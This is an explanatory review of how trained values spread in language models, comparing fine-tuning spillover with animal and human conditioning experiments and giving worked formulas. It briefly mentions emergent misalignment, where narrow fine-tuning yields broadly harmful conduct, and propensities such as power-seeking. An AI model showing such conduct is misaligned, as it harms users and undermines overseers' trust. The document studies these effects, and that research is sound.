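# How learned value associations combine and spread in trained models

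## What it means for a learned value to spread

A developer might train a language model only to state that it prefers some cheeses to others. Afterwards, the model may also favour a political value that earlier training linked to the preferred cheeses, or its political answers may not change.

Researchers who study generalisation, meaning how training on one set of examples changes behaviour elsewhere, want to know which of these happens and why. The answer matters to developers because training a model towards a trait they want, such as warmth or caution, may also give it traits that nobody chose. Psychologists have studied a related question since Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. They ask how an animal comes to fear or seek a signal that was never itself paired with a shock or food.

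### Links, chains and middle terms

A *value association* is a learned link between a thing and a favourable or unfavourable response to it, which may show in ratings, choices or conduct. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured such associations by how strongly models connected a name with the word "good". The researchers invented a system called Kingo and a company, Ramp AI, that had supposedly trained it. Models told that they were Kingo showed a strong preference for Ramp AI, so the favour spread to the company through its tie to an assumed identity. The researchers produced this effect with an instruction, without changing the models' training.

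*Propagation* is a change in a model's response to something it wasn't trained on, caused by training on something else. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to prefer six cheeses common in America over six European ones, and also to favour America. The finished models almost always picked the preferred cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did. Neither result is evidence of propagation, because the training targeted both preferences directly.

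In a *chain*, value spreads to an untrained item (A) through a *middle term* (X). The learner links A to X, X acquires value from an outcome, and A then acquires value too. In *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022) give the example of a dog bite. The bite is the outcome, dogs are X, and A is the park where people walk their dogs, which the victim avoids although nothing bad ever happened there. In the cheese case, the training signal is the outcome, the cheeses are X, and the political value is A.

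The two links can form in either order. In *second-order conditioning*, the experimenter first pairs X with the outcome, then pairs A with X, and tests A. In *sensory preconditioning*, the experimenter pairs A with X first, while both are still neutral. A model that reads documents linking cheeses to politics and only later learns to prefer the cheeses follows the order of sensory preconditioning. *Transitive inference* means judging that A ranks above C after learning only that A ranks above B and B above C. It differs from both kinds of conditioning because it requires an ordering of the items, not just links between them.

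### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. It takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most developers keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and methods in full, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training sequence.

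*Pretraining* comes first and is by far the largest stage, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The model learns to predict the next token of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Many of the links through which later training might spread a value presumably form at this stage, because writers mention certain foods, places and opinions together.

*Midtraining* is training on documents after pretraining and before the developer teaches the model how to behave as an assistant. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The boundary is loose. The Olmo mixture already contained some instructions and worked reasoning, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studies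 a version in which the documents describe facts, rules or motivations that should influence the model's later behaviour. An experimenter can use this stage to plant a link between A and X before giving either any value.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and the model learns to predict that answer token by token. The sets can be tiny. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used 50 examples to train each trait, while *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) started from 5,000 prompts for each value.

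*Preference optimisation* works from comparisons. For each prompt there are two answers, one preferred and one rejected. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to score answers and then trained the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the intermediate step. Their method, DPO, minimises this quantity over all the pairs:

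loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer probability π, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it probability π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the trained model stays to the starting model. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

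In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a program that checks a result or another language model with a list of criteria. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model produces several answers to one prompt. *COPO* (2025), a paper on a modified version of GRPO, describes how answers that score above the group average become more likely and those that score below it become less likely. Each answer's weight in the update is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the answers that scored 1 get a weight of +1 and those that scored 0 get −1.

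SFT teaches a model to reproduce supplied text, while GRPO strengthens high-scoring outputs the model already produces. Evidence that a value spreads under one method therefore does not establish that it spreads under the other.

Many of the experiments train a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small add-on to the network, and leave the original weights frozen. The network stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, and the network adds their product to the original. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-32 adapter for it, the size that Hunter and colleagues used, has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Training so few weights makes dozens of runs practical, but it also restricts the kind of change that training can make, so full retraining might spread a value differently.

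### Activations and directions

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input. A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, called activation space, and a *direction* is a line of movement through that space.

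To find a direction for a value, researchers collect answers that express the value and answers that oppose it, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Liu and colleagues built a direction for each of their values and compared the directions by the angles between them. A difference of averages may pick up something incidental, such as tone or length, so the direction needs to be tested. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested theirs by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it answers. At the best settings, the corresponding behaviour appeared in every answer.

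### Three explanations for a change nobody trained

If training on X changes a model's response to A, one explanation is a chain, in which the change spreads from X to A through a learned link between them. An experimenter can check this by inventing links and assigning them to models at random. Half the models learn that A goes with X and B with Y, while the other half learn that A goes with Y and B with X. All the models then learn to value X. If a chain is responsible, the first half will come to value A more, and the second half will come to value B more.

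In another common test, psychologists remove X's value afterwards and check whether A loses its value too. Gostolupce and colleagues report that the response to A usually falls in sensory preconditioning but often survives in second-order conditioning, so A may have got its value through X even if it keeps that value. In a neural network, the test could also wrongly suggest that A got its value through X, because retraining on X could lower A's value by some route other than the link between them.

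The other route is a *shared representation*, a single internal feature that many behaviours depend on, so that training one behaviour changes the others without any chain. Researchers have proposed this kind of explanation for *emergent misalignment*, the broadly harmful or hostile conduct that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. To distinguish a shared representation from a chain, researchers can remove one direction from the model's activations. If the behaviours share a representation, this should return the trained behaviour and all the untrained ones towards their old levels together, including behaviours that no document linked to one another. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a model might store a newly taught link by building a shared feature. Even then, random assignment shows whether the taught link was necessary.

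*Drift* is change that follows from almost any fine-tuning, whatever its target. The same change also appears after training on something neutral or on the opposite target. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found something close to drift while looking for a chain. Terry trained one copy of a model to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using just under a hundred examples for each. If the preference had spread from team to region to politics, the coastal model should have become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

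Both models changed their political answers in much the same way. When asked to rate their support for gay marriage from 0 to 9, both sometimes answered 1, where the original model had answered 9 with near certainty. Both often gave the US immigration enforcement agency 0, where the original had given it 5. This is strong evidence against a chain through the region in that experiment. It does not show that any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, because the two sets of examples shared a subject and a form. As Terry points out, both sets taught the model to voice opinions it had previously declined to give, and both left it less coherent.

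Hunter and colleagues study *propensities*, which are stable tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as flattery or seeking power. They call the measured change in one propensity when training targeted another *spillover*. To estimate drift with a cleaner control, they also trained models on examples written to bring out no particular propensity. This neutral training lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score for caring about the user by 0.34 standard deviations, while training aimed at various other traits lowered it by 0.99 on average. A researcher who had trained only one trait and seen this score fall might have attributed the decline to a specific link between that trait and care for the user, even though most other training would also have lowered the score.

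The three explanations are compatible. A single training run can move A through a link, a common feature and drift at once, and the measured change is the sum of the three effects.

### What counts as a value

Here, a *value* is a measured tendency to favour something by choosing it or acting on it. This definition leaves open whether a model feels anything. Liu and colleagues adopt the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action and show most clearly when challenged. They therefore give a model situations in which two values support different actions, and use a second model to score how closely the first model's actions follow each value.

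From these scores they compute how training on one value affects another. If the average score for the second value rises from a to a′, the effect is (a′ − a)/(1 − a), the share of the possible increase that occurred. If the score falls, the effect is (a′ − a)/a. For example, a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives +0.5, and a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 gives −0.75.

Studies that use the word "value" measure at least three different things, and a finding about one may not hold for another. The simplest is liking an item, which can be measured by a forced choice between two cheeses. Holding a general principle is more demanding, because the principle should apply to cases the model has not seen. Models with different principles can also make the same choice. Khursheed and colleagues trained two models on the same rules but gave them different reasons for following them. One model was to follow the rules because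 its constitution, a written statement of its intended character, assigned them, and the other because they served American interests. Both almost always chose the cheeses listed in the rules, but when asked why, the first cited its constitution and the second cited benefits to America.

Endorsing a principle is also weaker evidence than acting on it. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned them on decisions in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, for which 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation the two models still endorsed the charter about equally often, so interviews alone would not have revealed the difference.

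A model's confidence in its own course of action is its readiness to treat what it is doing as right and to continue when someone objects. This confidence could in principle spread from one activity to another without changing what the model likes or which principles it holds. The closest of the 24 traits that Hunter and colleagues measured is "certainty", which covers how firmly a model states and defends its positions relative to the evidence. That trait concerns confidence in claims, and a model could be overconfident about history but still stop work the moment a user objected. The score would therefore need a companion test of conduct before it could be used to measure confidence in a course of action.

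## Conditioning experiments in animals and people

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether an item can gain value through an intermediate item, and they have developed controls that researchers could adapt to language models.

### The two procedures and their controls

Pavlov paired a light with food until his dogs salivated at the light. When he later paired a tone with the light, the dogs salivated at the tone too. Honey and Dwyer (2021) recount in *Higher-Order Conditioning* that Pavlov called such responses "in most cases very weak" and saw large differences between dogs. Other researchers have since obtained the effect many times, in species from fruit flies to humans.

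A fear experiment with rats shows how second-order conditioning works. In the first stage, a mild shock repeatedly follows a light (X) until the rat freezes whenever it sees the light. In the second stage, a tone (A) sounds, the light comes on as the tone ends, and no shock follows. The experimenter then plays the tone alone and measures how much the rat freezes. Gostolupce and colleagues report that four second-stage trials can be enough to make the rat freeze at the tone.

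In sensory preconditioning, the tone-light trials come first, and eight can be enough. The light-shock trials follow, without the tone. The final test is again the tone alone.

Freezing at the tone is weak evidence by itself that a rat has linked the tone with the light, because a rat that has recently been shocked may freeze at any sudden sound. Experimenters therefore add an unpaired group, which gets the same number of tones, lights and shocks, but with the tones and lights at separate times. If the paired rats freeze more at the tone than the unpaired rats, the pairing must be responsible.

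*How common is a common error term?* (2022), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which the unpaired group changed the conclusion. Espinet and colleagues played rats a tone followed by white noise, then paired the noise with food. The rats later responded to the tone, as expected from a chain of associations. However, rats that had heard the tone and noise separately responded just as much, probably because the two sounds were alike.

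Another solution is to teach every subject two chains, only one of which ends in something valuable. Barron, Reeve and colleagues (2020), in *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, played mice two sounds, each followed by its own light. One light then signalled a drop of sucrose and the other a drop of water. In the test, the mice heard only the sounds and spent more time near the dispenser after the sound that had been paired with the sucrose light. General excitement or familiarity would have affected responses to both sounds equally, so it can't explain the difference.

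### Two accounts of the response to A

On the first account, A has no value of its own. A reminds the animal of X, X reminds it of the outcome, and the animal responds to the outcome it expects. It has to go through this associative chain each time it encounters A.

On the second account, A acquires its own stored link during training. In second-order conditioning this could happen on the tone-light trials, because the light makes the rat think of shock, or feel afraid, while the tone is still fresh in memory. In sensory preconditioning it could happen on the light-shock trials, where the light would remind the rat of the tone and the remembered tone would become linked to the shock.

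Shohamy and Daw (2015), in *Integrating memories to guide decisions*, describe the same contrast as a difference in timing. The learner may combine its memories when it faces a choice, or it may have combined them earlier, when it learned about X. The choice looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to intervene between training and test to tell them apart.

### The extinction and devaluation tests

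One intervention is *extinction*. The experimenter presents X repeatedly without the outcome until the animal stops responding to it, and then tests A. The other is *devaluation*, which makes the outcome itself less important, for example by repeating a loud noise until the animal gets used to it. The accounts predict different results:

| What A leads to | After extinction of X | After devaluation of the outcome |
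|---|---|---|
| X, and through X the outcome (a chain) | Response to A falls | Response to A falls |
| A memory of the outcome, without X | Response to A survives | Response to A falls |
| An emotional state or a response, without a memory of the outcome | Response to A survives | Response to A survives |

The University of Alberta course page *Study 5* traces the reasoning behind the extinction test to a 1958 proposal by the psychologist William Rozeboom. Rizley and Rescorla ran the test with shock in 1972 and found that extinguishing X weakened the response to A after sensory preconditioning but not after second-order conditioning. Holland and Rescorla found the same pattern with food in 1975, both when they extinguished X and when they devalued the food instead.

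Sensory preconditioning therefore usually matches the first row of the table, and second-order conditioning usually matches the third. After second-order conditioning, the tone seems to frighten the rat directly, whether or not the rat still expects the light or the shock. Gostolupce and colleagues conclude that A becomes linked to the motivational state that the outcome produced.

The rat still learns that A goes with X. Rats tend to rear on their hind legs at visual signals but not at sounds, and they rear at a sound if it has preceded a light. In experiments with a sound as A and a light as X, extinguishing the response to the light stopped the rats from rearing at the sound, but they still went to the food cup when they heard it. The link between A and X controlled rearing but had little influence on whether the rats went to the food cup.

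There are exceptions in both directions. If A and X appear at the same moment, extinguishing the response to X also weakens the second-order response to A, perhaps because the animal stores the two as one unit. The same can happen when the animal perceives A and X through the same sense. In one experiment, pigeons learned to peck a white light that came before grain, and then a blue light that came before the white one. They pecked less at the blue light after the experimenters had extinguished their response to the white one. Conversely, Honey and Dwyer cite experiments on sensory preconditioning in which A kept its effect after the response to X was extinguished. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the order of training alone which kind of link the animal has formed.

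### The chain rule

If A does work through X, the simplest estimate of its strength is the product of the two links:

strength(A → outcome) = strength(A → X) × strength(X → outcome)

Suppose the link from A to X has a strength of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the link from X to the outcome has a strength of 0.9. Multiplying these gives the chain from A to the outcome a strength of 0.72. If another item, B, leads to A with a strength of 0.7, the chain from B to the outcome has a strength of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. Strength falls much faster along a chain when the links are weak. With every link at 0.3, two links give 0.09 and three give 0.027, so distant items should change very little unless every link is strong. The rule also explains why extinction of X should weaken A. If X's link to the outcome falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the chain from A falls from 0.72 to 0.08.

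For probabilities, the product is correct provided that A affects the outcome only through X. Suppose X occurs 90% of the time when A is present and 10% of the time when A is absent, a difference of 0.8, and the outcome occurs 80% of the time with X and 20% of the time without it, a difference of 0.6. The outcome's probability is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 with A and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 without A. A therefore raises the probability by 0.48, which equals 0.8 × 0.6.

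People do not fully follow this rule. Lee (2021), in *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans*, reviews an experiment in which Baetu and Baker showed participants three lights. Participants learned how the first light related to the second on trials where a cover hid the third, and how the second related to the third on trials where a cover hid the first. When both relations were positive, participants judged that the first light made the third more likely, but their ratings were closer to zero than the product. They may have lacked confidence about a relation they had never seen. They may also have treated the hidden third light as off, which would have taught them that it did not follow the first.

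### How Honey and Dwyer amend the rule

Several findings conflict with a simple product. Such a product predicts that a gap between X and the outcome, which normally weakens the response to X, will also weaken the response to A. In *Temporal encoding in trace conditioning*, Cole, Barnet and Miller (1995) gave rats a signal (X) followed by a shock, either immediately or after five seconds. They then presented a second signal (A) right after X, without shock. Rats trained with the gap responded less to X but more to A.

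Cole and his co-authors concluded that rats learn when events occur as well as which events go together. In the group with the gap, the second signal began about five seconds before the shock was due, so it was a useful warning. In the other group, it began when the shock was due.

The response to A can also differ in kind from the response to X. In an experiment that Honey and Dwyer describe, pigeons pecked harder at a light that signalled food than at one that signalled water. The experimenter then paired a new light with each. The pigeons pecked at both new lights with equal force. If the new lights had simply evoked food and water through a chain of associations, the pigeons should have pecked harder at the one paired with the food light.

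Honey and Dwyer keep the chain but change how it forms and how it affects behaviour. In their model, two events that occur together become linked in both directions. The link from A to X changes on each trial by

ΔV(A→X) = α(A) × [α(X) − ΣV(X)]

where α is how intense a stimulus seems and ΣV(X) is how strongly everything present already predicts X. If both intensities are 0.8, the first trial adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second adds 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.64) = 0.128, and the link approaches its limit of 0.8. A similar rule builds the link from X back to A. This explains why sensory preconditioning still works when X comes before A in the first stage, an order that would leave a one-way chain with no link from A to X.

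The second part of the chain then combines both directions of the link between X and the outcome:

V(chain) = |V(A→X)| × [V(X→outcome) + |V(X→outcome)| × V(outcome→X)]

With every link at 0.8, the plain product is 0.64, while this formula gives 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.64), or about 1.15. The model divides this total among responses suited to A, X and the outcome, in proportion to how intense each one seems at the test. Here A and the remembered X each have an intensity of 0.8, and the outcome, remembered through two links, has 0.64. The outcome's share is 0.64 / 2.24, or 29%, which gives behaviour directed at the outcome a strength of about 0.33. In the pigeon experiment, pecking at a light would reflect the shares of A and X, and the force of the pecks would reflect the outcome's share. That is why the pigeons could peck at the new lights without showing the difference in force.

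For second-order conditioning, Honey and Dwyer add a negative term, because A appeared on trials when X led the animal to expect an outcome that did not occur. In their simulations, responses directed at the outcome were far weaker after second-order conditioning than after sensory preconditioning, and second-order conditioning disappeared when the stimuli were less intense.

Their last change to the model reduces the response when the X that A calls to mind differs in intensity from the X an animal sees. The remembered X may seem fainter. A gap before the outcome lets X fade, so the animal learns about a fainter X that may better match the remembered one. In simulations, making X 10% fainter during conditioning could increase the response to A by 10% to 20%.

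The same idea weakens the extinction test. Presenting X without the outcome may extinguish the response to the X that the animal sees but not to the X it remembers. A could then keep its effect even though it still works through a chain. Either result is therefore consistent with the model, and an experimenter could predict which will occur only by knowing how closely the remembered X matches the real one.

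### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Similarity between A and X helps second-order learning. Pigeons learned second-order responses faster when both signals were colours, or both were lines at different angles, than when one was a colour and the other a line. Controls showed that the birds were not simply confusing the two signals. In another experiment, A was a colourless triangle or square and X was a red triangle or square, and pigeons learned better when the shapes matched.

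Timing affects sensory preconditioning and second-order conditioning differently. Presenting A and X together produces stronger sensory preconditioning than presenting one after the other. In second-order conditioning, both arrangements can produce similar levels of responding, but responding to A depends more on X after simultaneous pairings.

The number of pairings needed varies widely. In the food experiments that Gostolupce and colleagues review, pigeons received up to 100 second-order trials over ten days and rats 40 over four days. Sensory preconditioning with rewards took 200 trials in one pigeon experiment but only 12 in some rat experiments. When the outcome was severe illness, a single pairing of a taste with a place was enough for either procedure. A strong link between X and the outcome can therefore make up for having very few pairings of A with X.

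The link from A to X also depends on what the animal already knows. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard theory of conditioning, describes learning as the correction of errors:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here αβ is the speed of learning, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is how strongly all the signals present together already predict it. Suppose αβ is 0.2 and λ is 1. A new signal on its own gains 0.2 on its first trial. If it appears beside a signal that already has a strength of 0.9, it gains only 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02, an effect psychologists call *blocking*.

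Blocking also occurs when animals learn associations without a reward. *How common is a common error term?* describes an experiment in which Sharpe and colleagues first taught rats that one signal preceded another, X. They then presented new signals together with the first one before X, and in other trials presented an unfamiliar pair of signals before X. After the rats learned that X signaled food, they responded less to the signals that had appeared with the familiar one than to those from the unfamiliar pair. A signal may therefore gain little value from frequent pairings with X if another signal already predicts X.

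### How many pairings can reverse the effect

More pairings with X can give A the opposite value. In second-order conditioning, A and X appear together without the outcome, so the animal can learn that A means the outcome will not come. Such a signal is called a *conditioned inhibitor*. In the Rescorla-Wagner formula, if X has a strength of 0.9 and nothing follows, λ is 0, and A changes by 0.2 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.18 on the first trial. If further trials of X with the outcome keep X at 0.9, A continues towards −0.9.

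Gostolupce and colleagues report that Stout and colleagues followed this reversal in rats, measuring fear by how much a signal made the rats stop licking for water. After 20 trials with A and X together, inhibition already outweighed second-order conditioning. After 100 trials, A had become a conditioned inhibitor, whether it appeared with X or just before it.

Researchers use two tests to distinguish an inhibitor from a signal that has no effect. An inhibitor should reduce the response to another signal when the two appear together. If the inhibitor later comes before the outcome, the animal should also be slow to learn the association.

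Researchers disagree about what happens to the original learning. Rescorla suggested that second-order conditioning is a brief early phase that inhibition gradually overrides. Other results suggest that A can have a positive and a negative link at once, so a response of zero could mean that two opposite effects are cancelling out.

### Why second-order conditioning is hard to obtain in people

Lee found only a few studies that demonstrated second-order conditioning in people, compared with a large literature on animals. In the first, from 1982, Davey and Arulampalam paired a geometric shape with a loud noise and then paired a picture with the shape. The picture later produced a stronger skin response, a sign of arousal, than a control picture. A second group, which had experienced the shape and noise at separate times, showed no such difference.

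Lee attributes the scarcity mainly to how quickly people learn the negative relation between A and the outcome. The successful studies either directed participants to learn which items went together or gave them little time to think. In one, participants played a doctor finding out which foods gave a patient migraines. One food (X) caused a migraine when eaten alone but not when eaten with another food (A). Participants who had three seconds for each prediction later rated A as a more likely cause of migraine than a control food. In a similar experiment, Lee and Livesey allowed 1.5 seconds and again found second-order conditioning, while groups with unlimited time gave answers closer to inhibition.

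The few extinction and devaluation tests in people have given conflicting results, so it is unclear whether the usual animal pattern holds for people. Jara and colleagues told participants that a chemical produced a disease and that the disease was linked to a substance in the blood. Extinguishing the link between the disease and the substance did not change how strongly participants connected the chemical with the substance. Craddock and colleagues used a different task and found that extinction did weaken the effect. When Davey and McKenna let participants get used to a loud tone, the second-order response fell in those who no longer disliked the tone, unlike in most animal experiments.

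### Attitudes that spread to associated people

In second-order conditioning, someone asked to predict whether the outcome will follow A should say no, but there is no correct answer when they rate how much they like A. Walther (2002), in *Guilty by Mere Association*, used such ratings to test what she called the *spreading attitude effect*. If people see Peter with Paul, and later see Paul with someone they dislike, they may come to dislike Peter as well.

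In the first experiment, 40 students rated 90 photographs of men's faces on a scale from −100 to 100. A computer then chose faces that each student found neutral and faces that the student liked very much (scores above 80). Students in the experimental group saw one neutral face (A) followed by another (X) five times, and then saw X followed by a liked face five times. For comparison, they also saw a second pair of neutral faces, one of which later appeared with another neutral face. The other face in this pair was the control for A. It appeared as often as A and in the same kind of sequence, and differed only in that its sequence ended with a neutral face instead of a liked one.

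The comparison with the control face was essential because students tended to like neutral faces less after seeing them repeatedly. This decline is a counterpart of drift, and comparing only A's ratings before and after would have mixed it with any spread of liking. Liking for A rose relative to the control face, but the difference was uncertain. The one-sided p-value was about 0.06, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.12.

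Walther ran four more experiments. One, with 20 students, used disliked faces and produced a similar result, again at about 0.06. In another, with 48 students, the effect persisted after five further presentations of the faces on their own. A third, with 30 students, reversed the order of training and still produced second-order conditioning, mainly as a difference between faces linked to liked people and faces linked to disliked people. In the last, with 53 students, the effect was larger among those who had to remember an eight-digit number during the task.

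Across the five experiments, the mean effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.63. All ten comparisons in the average were in the predicted direction, with effects from 0.22 to 0.81. That consistency is better evidence than any single experiment, since most of them were small.

The extinction result does not show whether liking for A depended on X. Rizley and Rescorla's test works because extinction removes the response to X, but Walther's students still liked X almost as much after extinction as before. They would therefore have kept liking A even if that liking depended on X. To find out whether it did, an experimenter would have to make students stop liking X, for instance by pairing X with someone they disliked, and then test A.

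### Rewards and threats that spread through memory

Wimmer and Shohamy (2012), in *Preference by Association*, studied how money changes the value of things people merely remember. Twenty-eight participants did the task in a brain scanner (Live Science, *Brain's Unconscious Bias Sways Decisions*). They first saw pairs of images. Then half of a set of circle images earned them $1 (Medical Xpress, 2012). Finally, they chose between images that had never earned anything, and Wimmer and Shohamy measured how often they preferred an image whose partner had earned money to one whose partner had not.

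They found that rewards activated established memories and that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, helped value spread to the items in them. Shohamy and Daw explain that brain activity specific to A reappeared while people were learning that X brought money. The stronger this activity was, the more people later favoured A. This supports the account in which A gains its own link to the reward before people have to choose.

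In *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference*, Wang, Schoenbaum and Kahnt (2020) found more evidence that people follow a chain of associations when tested. They taught 24 people eight pairs of images that led to $1 and eight that led to nothing, then asked them to predict what each image would lead to. People predicted money more often for the first images of rewarded pairs than for the first images of unrewarded pairs. They also took longer to answer about these images than about the images that had come directly before the money, as they would if they had to work through an extra step. At the same time, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating outcomes, carried information about the associated image and the expected outcome.

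The effect was stronger in people who remembered the pairs better, with a correlation of 0.68 between memory and the difference in predictions. That fits the chain rule, in which the product depends on the link from A to X. Wang and colleagues may also have encouraged reasoning by asking for predictions, whereas Wimmer and Shohamy asked only for choices.

The mouse experiment suggests that both processes occur in the same animal, which uses the chain at first and then begins to store a shortcut. When Barron and colleagues used light to silence cells in the hippocampus while the mice heard the sounds (A), the preference for the sucrose sound disappeared. Silencing the same cells during the visual signals (X) did not affect the preference for the sucrose light. During rest, however, cells that represented the sound and cells that represented the sucrose increasingly fired together, even though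 the sound and the sucrose had never occurred together.

In *Semantic structures facilitate threat memory integration throughout the medial temporal lobe*, Cooper, Hennings and colleagues (2024) tested whether fear could spread to a whole category. They showed 35 people pictures of animals with one shape and pictures of tools with another, then paired one of the shapes with electric shocks. They presented new pictures from both categories later that day and again the next day.

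On average, fear did not spread to the linked category. People's skin responses to the new pictures did not differ reliably between the categories, and people did not expect more shocks with the linked one. In two of the four tests, they expected slightly fewer. Skin responses in the first test rose for people who considered the pictures especially typical of the linked category, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.046).

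Other measures did change. A day later, people had better memory for pictures from the linked category that they had seen before the shocks, and they rated the category's members as more typical. Brain activity also became more similar across pictures from that category, and this change lasted more than a day in the hippocampus and a neighbouring region. These findings are better evidence that the category became more prominent in memory than that people came to fear it, although Cooper and colleagues present them as evidence that the threat had spread. Researchers who recorded only brain activity could easily have missed the difference.

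### Whether the effects require awareness and reasoning

Psychologists disagree about how people form attitudes from seeing two things together. On an *associative* view, this creates a link that can change a feeling without the person noticing. On a *propositional* view, the person forms a belief, such as "Paul spends time with Marc", and draws a conclusion from it. The difference matters for how value spreads, because a link should transfer a feeling even when the person would reject the conclusion, while a belief should lose its effect once the person learns that the connection means nothing.

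Walther favours the associative view. Hardly any of her participants could describe the pairings afterwards, and excluding the few who noticed a pattern did not remove the effects. Bownds (2012), in *Mechanism of unconscious internal bias in our choices*, similarly describes participants in Wimmer and Shohamy's experiment as choosing an associated object without really knowing why. Medical Xpress suggested that the findings might help explain racism, which is a large extrapolation from choices between neutral images.

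A much larger experiment gives reason to doubt such claims. In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues repeated, with 1,478 people in twelve laboratories, a well-known study in which people watch for certain cartoon characters while other characters appear beside pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. A small effect remained when they used the original study's criterion to exclude participants who were aware of these pairings, but they found no effect with any of three other criteria.

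The earlier literature had similar weaknesses. The average effect across 23 studies was 0.20 standard deviations, but after a correction for unpublished null results it fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Moran and colleagues tested direct pairings, not the spread of value through an intermediate stimulus. Still, if people need to notice a direct pairing before it changes their attitude, it would be surprising for a longer chain to work without awareness.

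Questionnaires can't fully settle the matter, because someone may notice a pairing and forget it before being asked, or may form an attitude unconsciously and work out the pairing later. Walther's memory task avoids this problem by interfering with thinking during learning. If the effect depended on deliberate reasoning, remembering a number should have weakened it, but the effect grew. The difference between the groups was only modestly reliable (p = 0.04), so it needs a larger replication.

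Second-order conditioning doesn't always require deliberate reasoning, since goldfish and fruit flies also show it. People may still reach the same result by thinking, and the time available seems to affect which process prevails. When Lee and Livesey gave their hurried participants a written summary of the trials and unlimited time to consider it, the participants reversed their judgments and treated A as a sign that the outcome would not occur.

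The two kinds of learning can also coexist in one person. Lee describes an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues in which X produced an outcome on its own but not when combined with A. Participants predicted that A would prevent the outcome, but in a rapid sorting task they were faster to put A with that outcome than with an unrelated one. They had learned both that A and the outcome belonged together and that A meant the outcome would not happen.

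## Transitive inference and the linking of separately learned facts

In the conditioning experiments, A gains value because it is paired with X. People and animals can also learn which of two items ranks higher, and then rank pairs they have never compared. A learner can do this without storing any link between the items, although the result can look like value passing along a chain.

### How one score per item gives the right order

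*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains why three items make a poor test of transitive inference. If a child learns that Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol, Alice is always the taller one and Carol never is, so the child could rank Alice above Carol without thinking about Betty. Bryant and Trabasso therefore used five rods and taught children the four neighbouring pairs (A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E). The most informative test is B against D, because each is the longer rod in one training pair and the shorter rod in another.

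Suppose a learner keeps one score for each item and predicts a comparison by subtracting one score from the other. All scores start at zero, and the training target is a difference of 1 between neighbours. In each round, for every trained pair, the learner raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by a tenth of that pair's error.

In the first round every error is 1. A gains 0.1 and E loses 0.1, while B, C and D each gain and lose 0.1 and stay at zero. In the second round the difference between A and B is 0.1, so the error for that pair is 0.9. B loses 0.09 in the comparison with A and gains 0.1 in the comparison with C, which leaves it at 0.01. By symmetry, D ends at −0.01, so B now ranks above D.

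| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| After round 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| After round 3 | 0.272 | 0.027 | 0 | −0.027 | −0.272 |
| After many rounds | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

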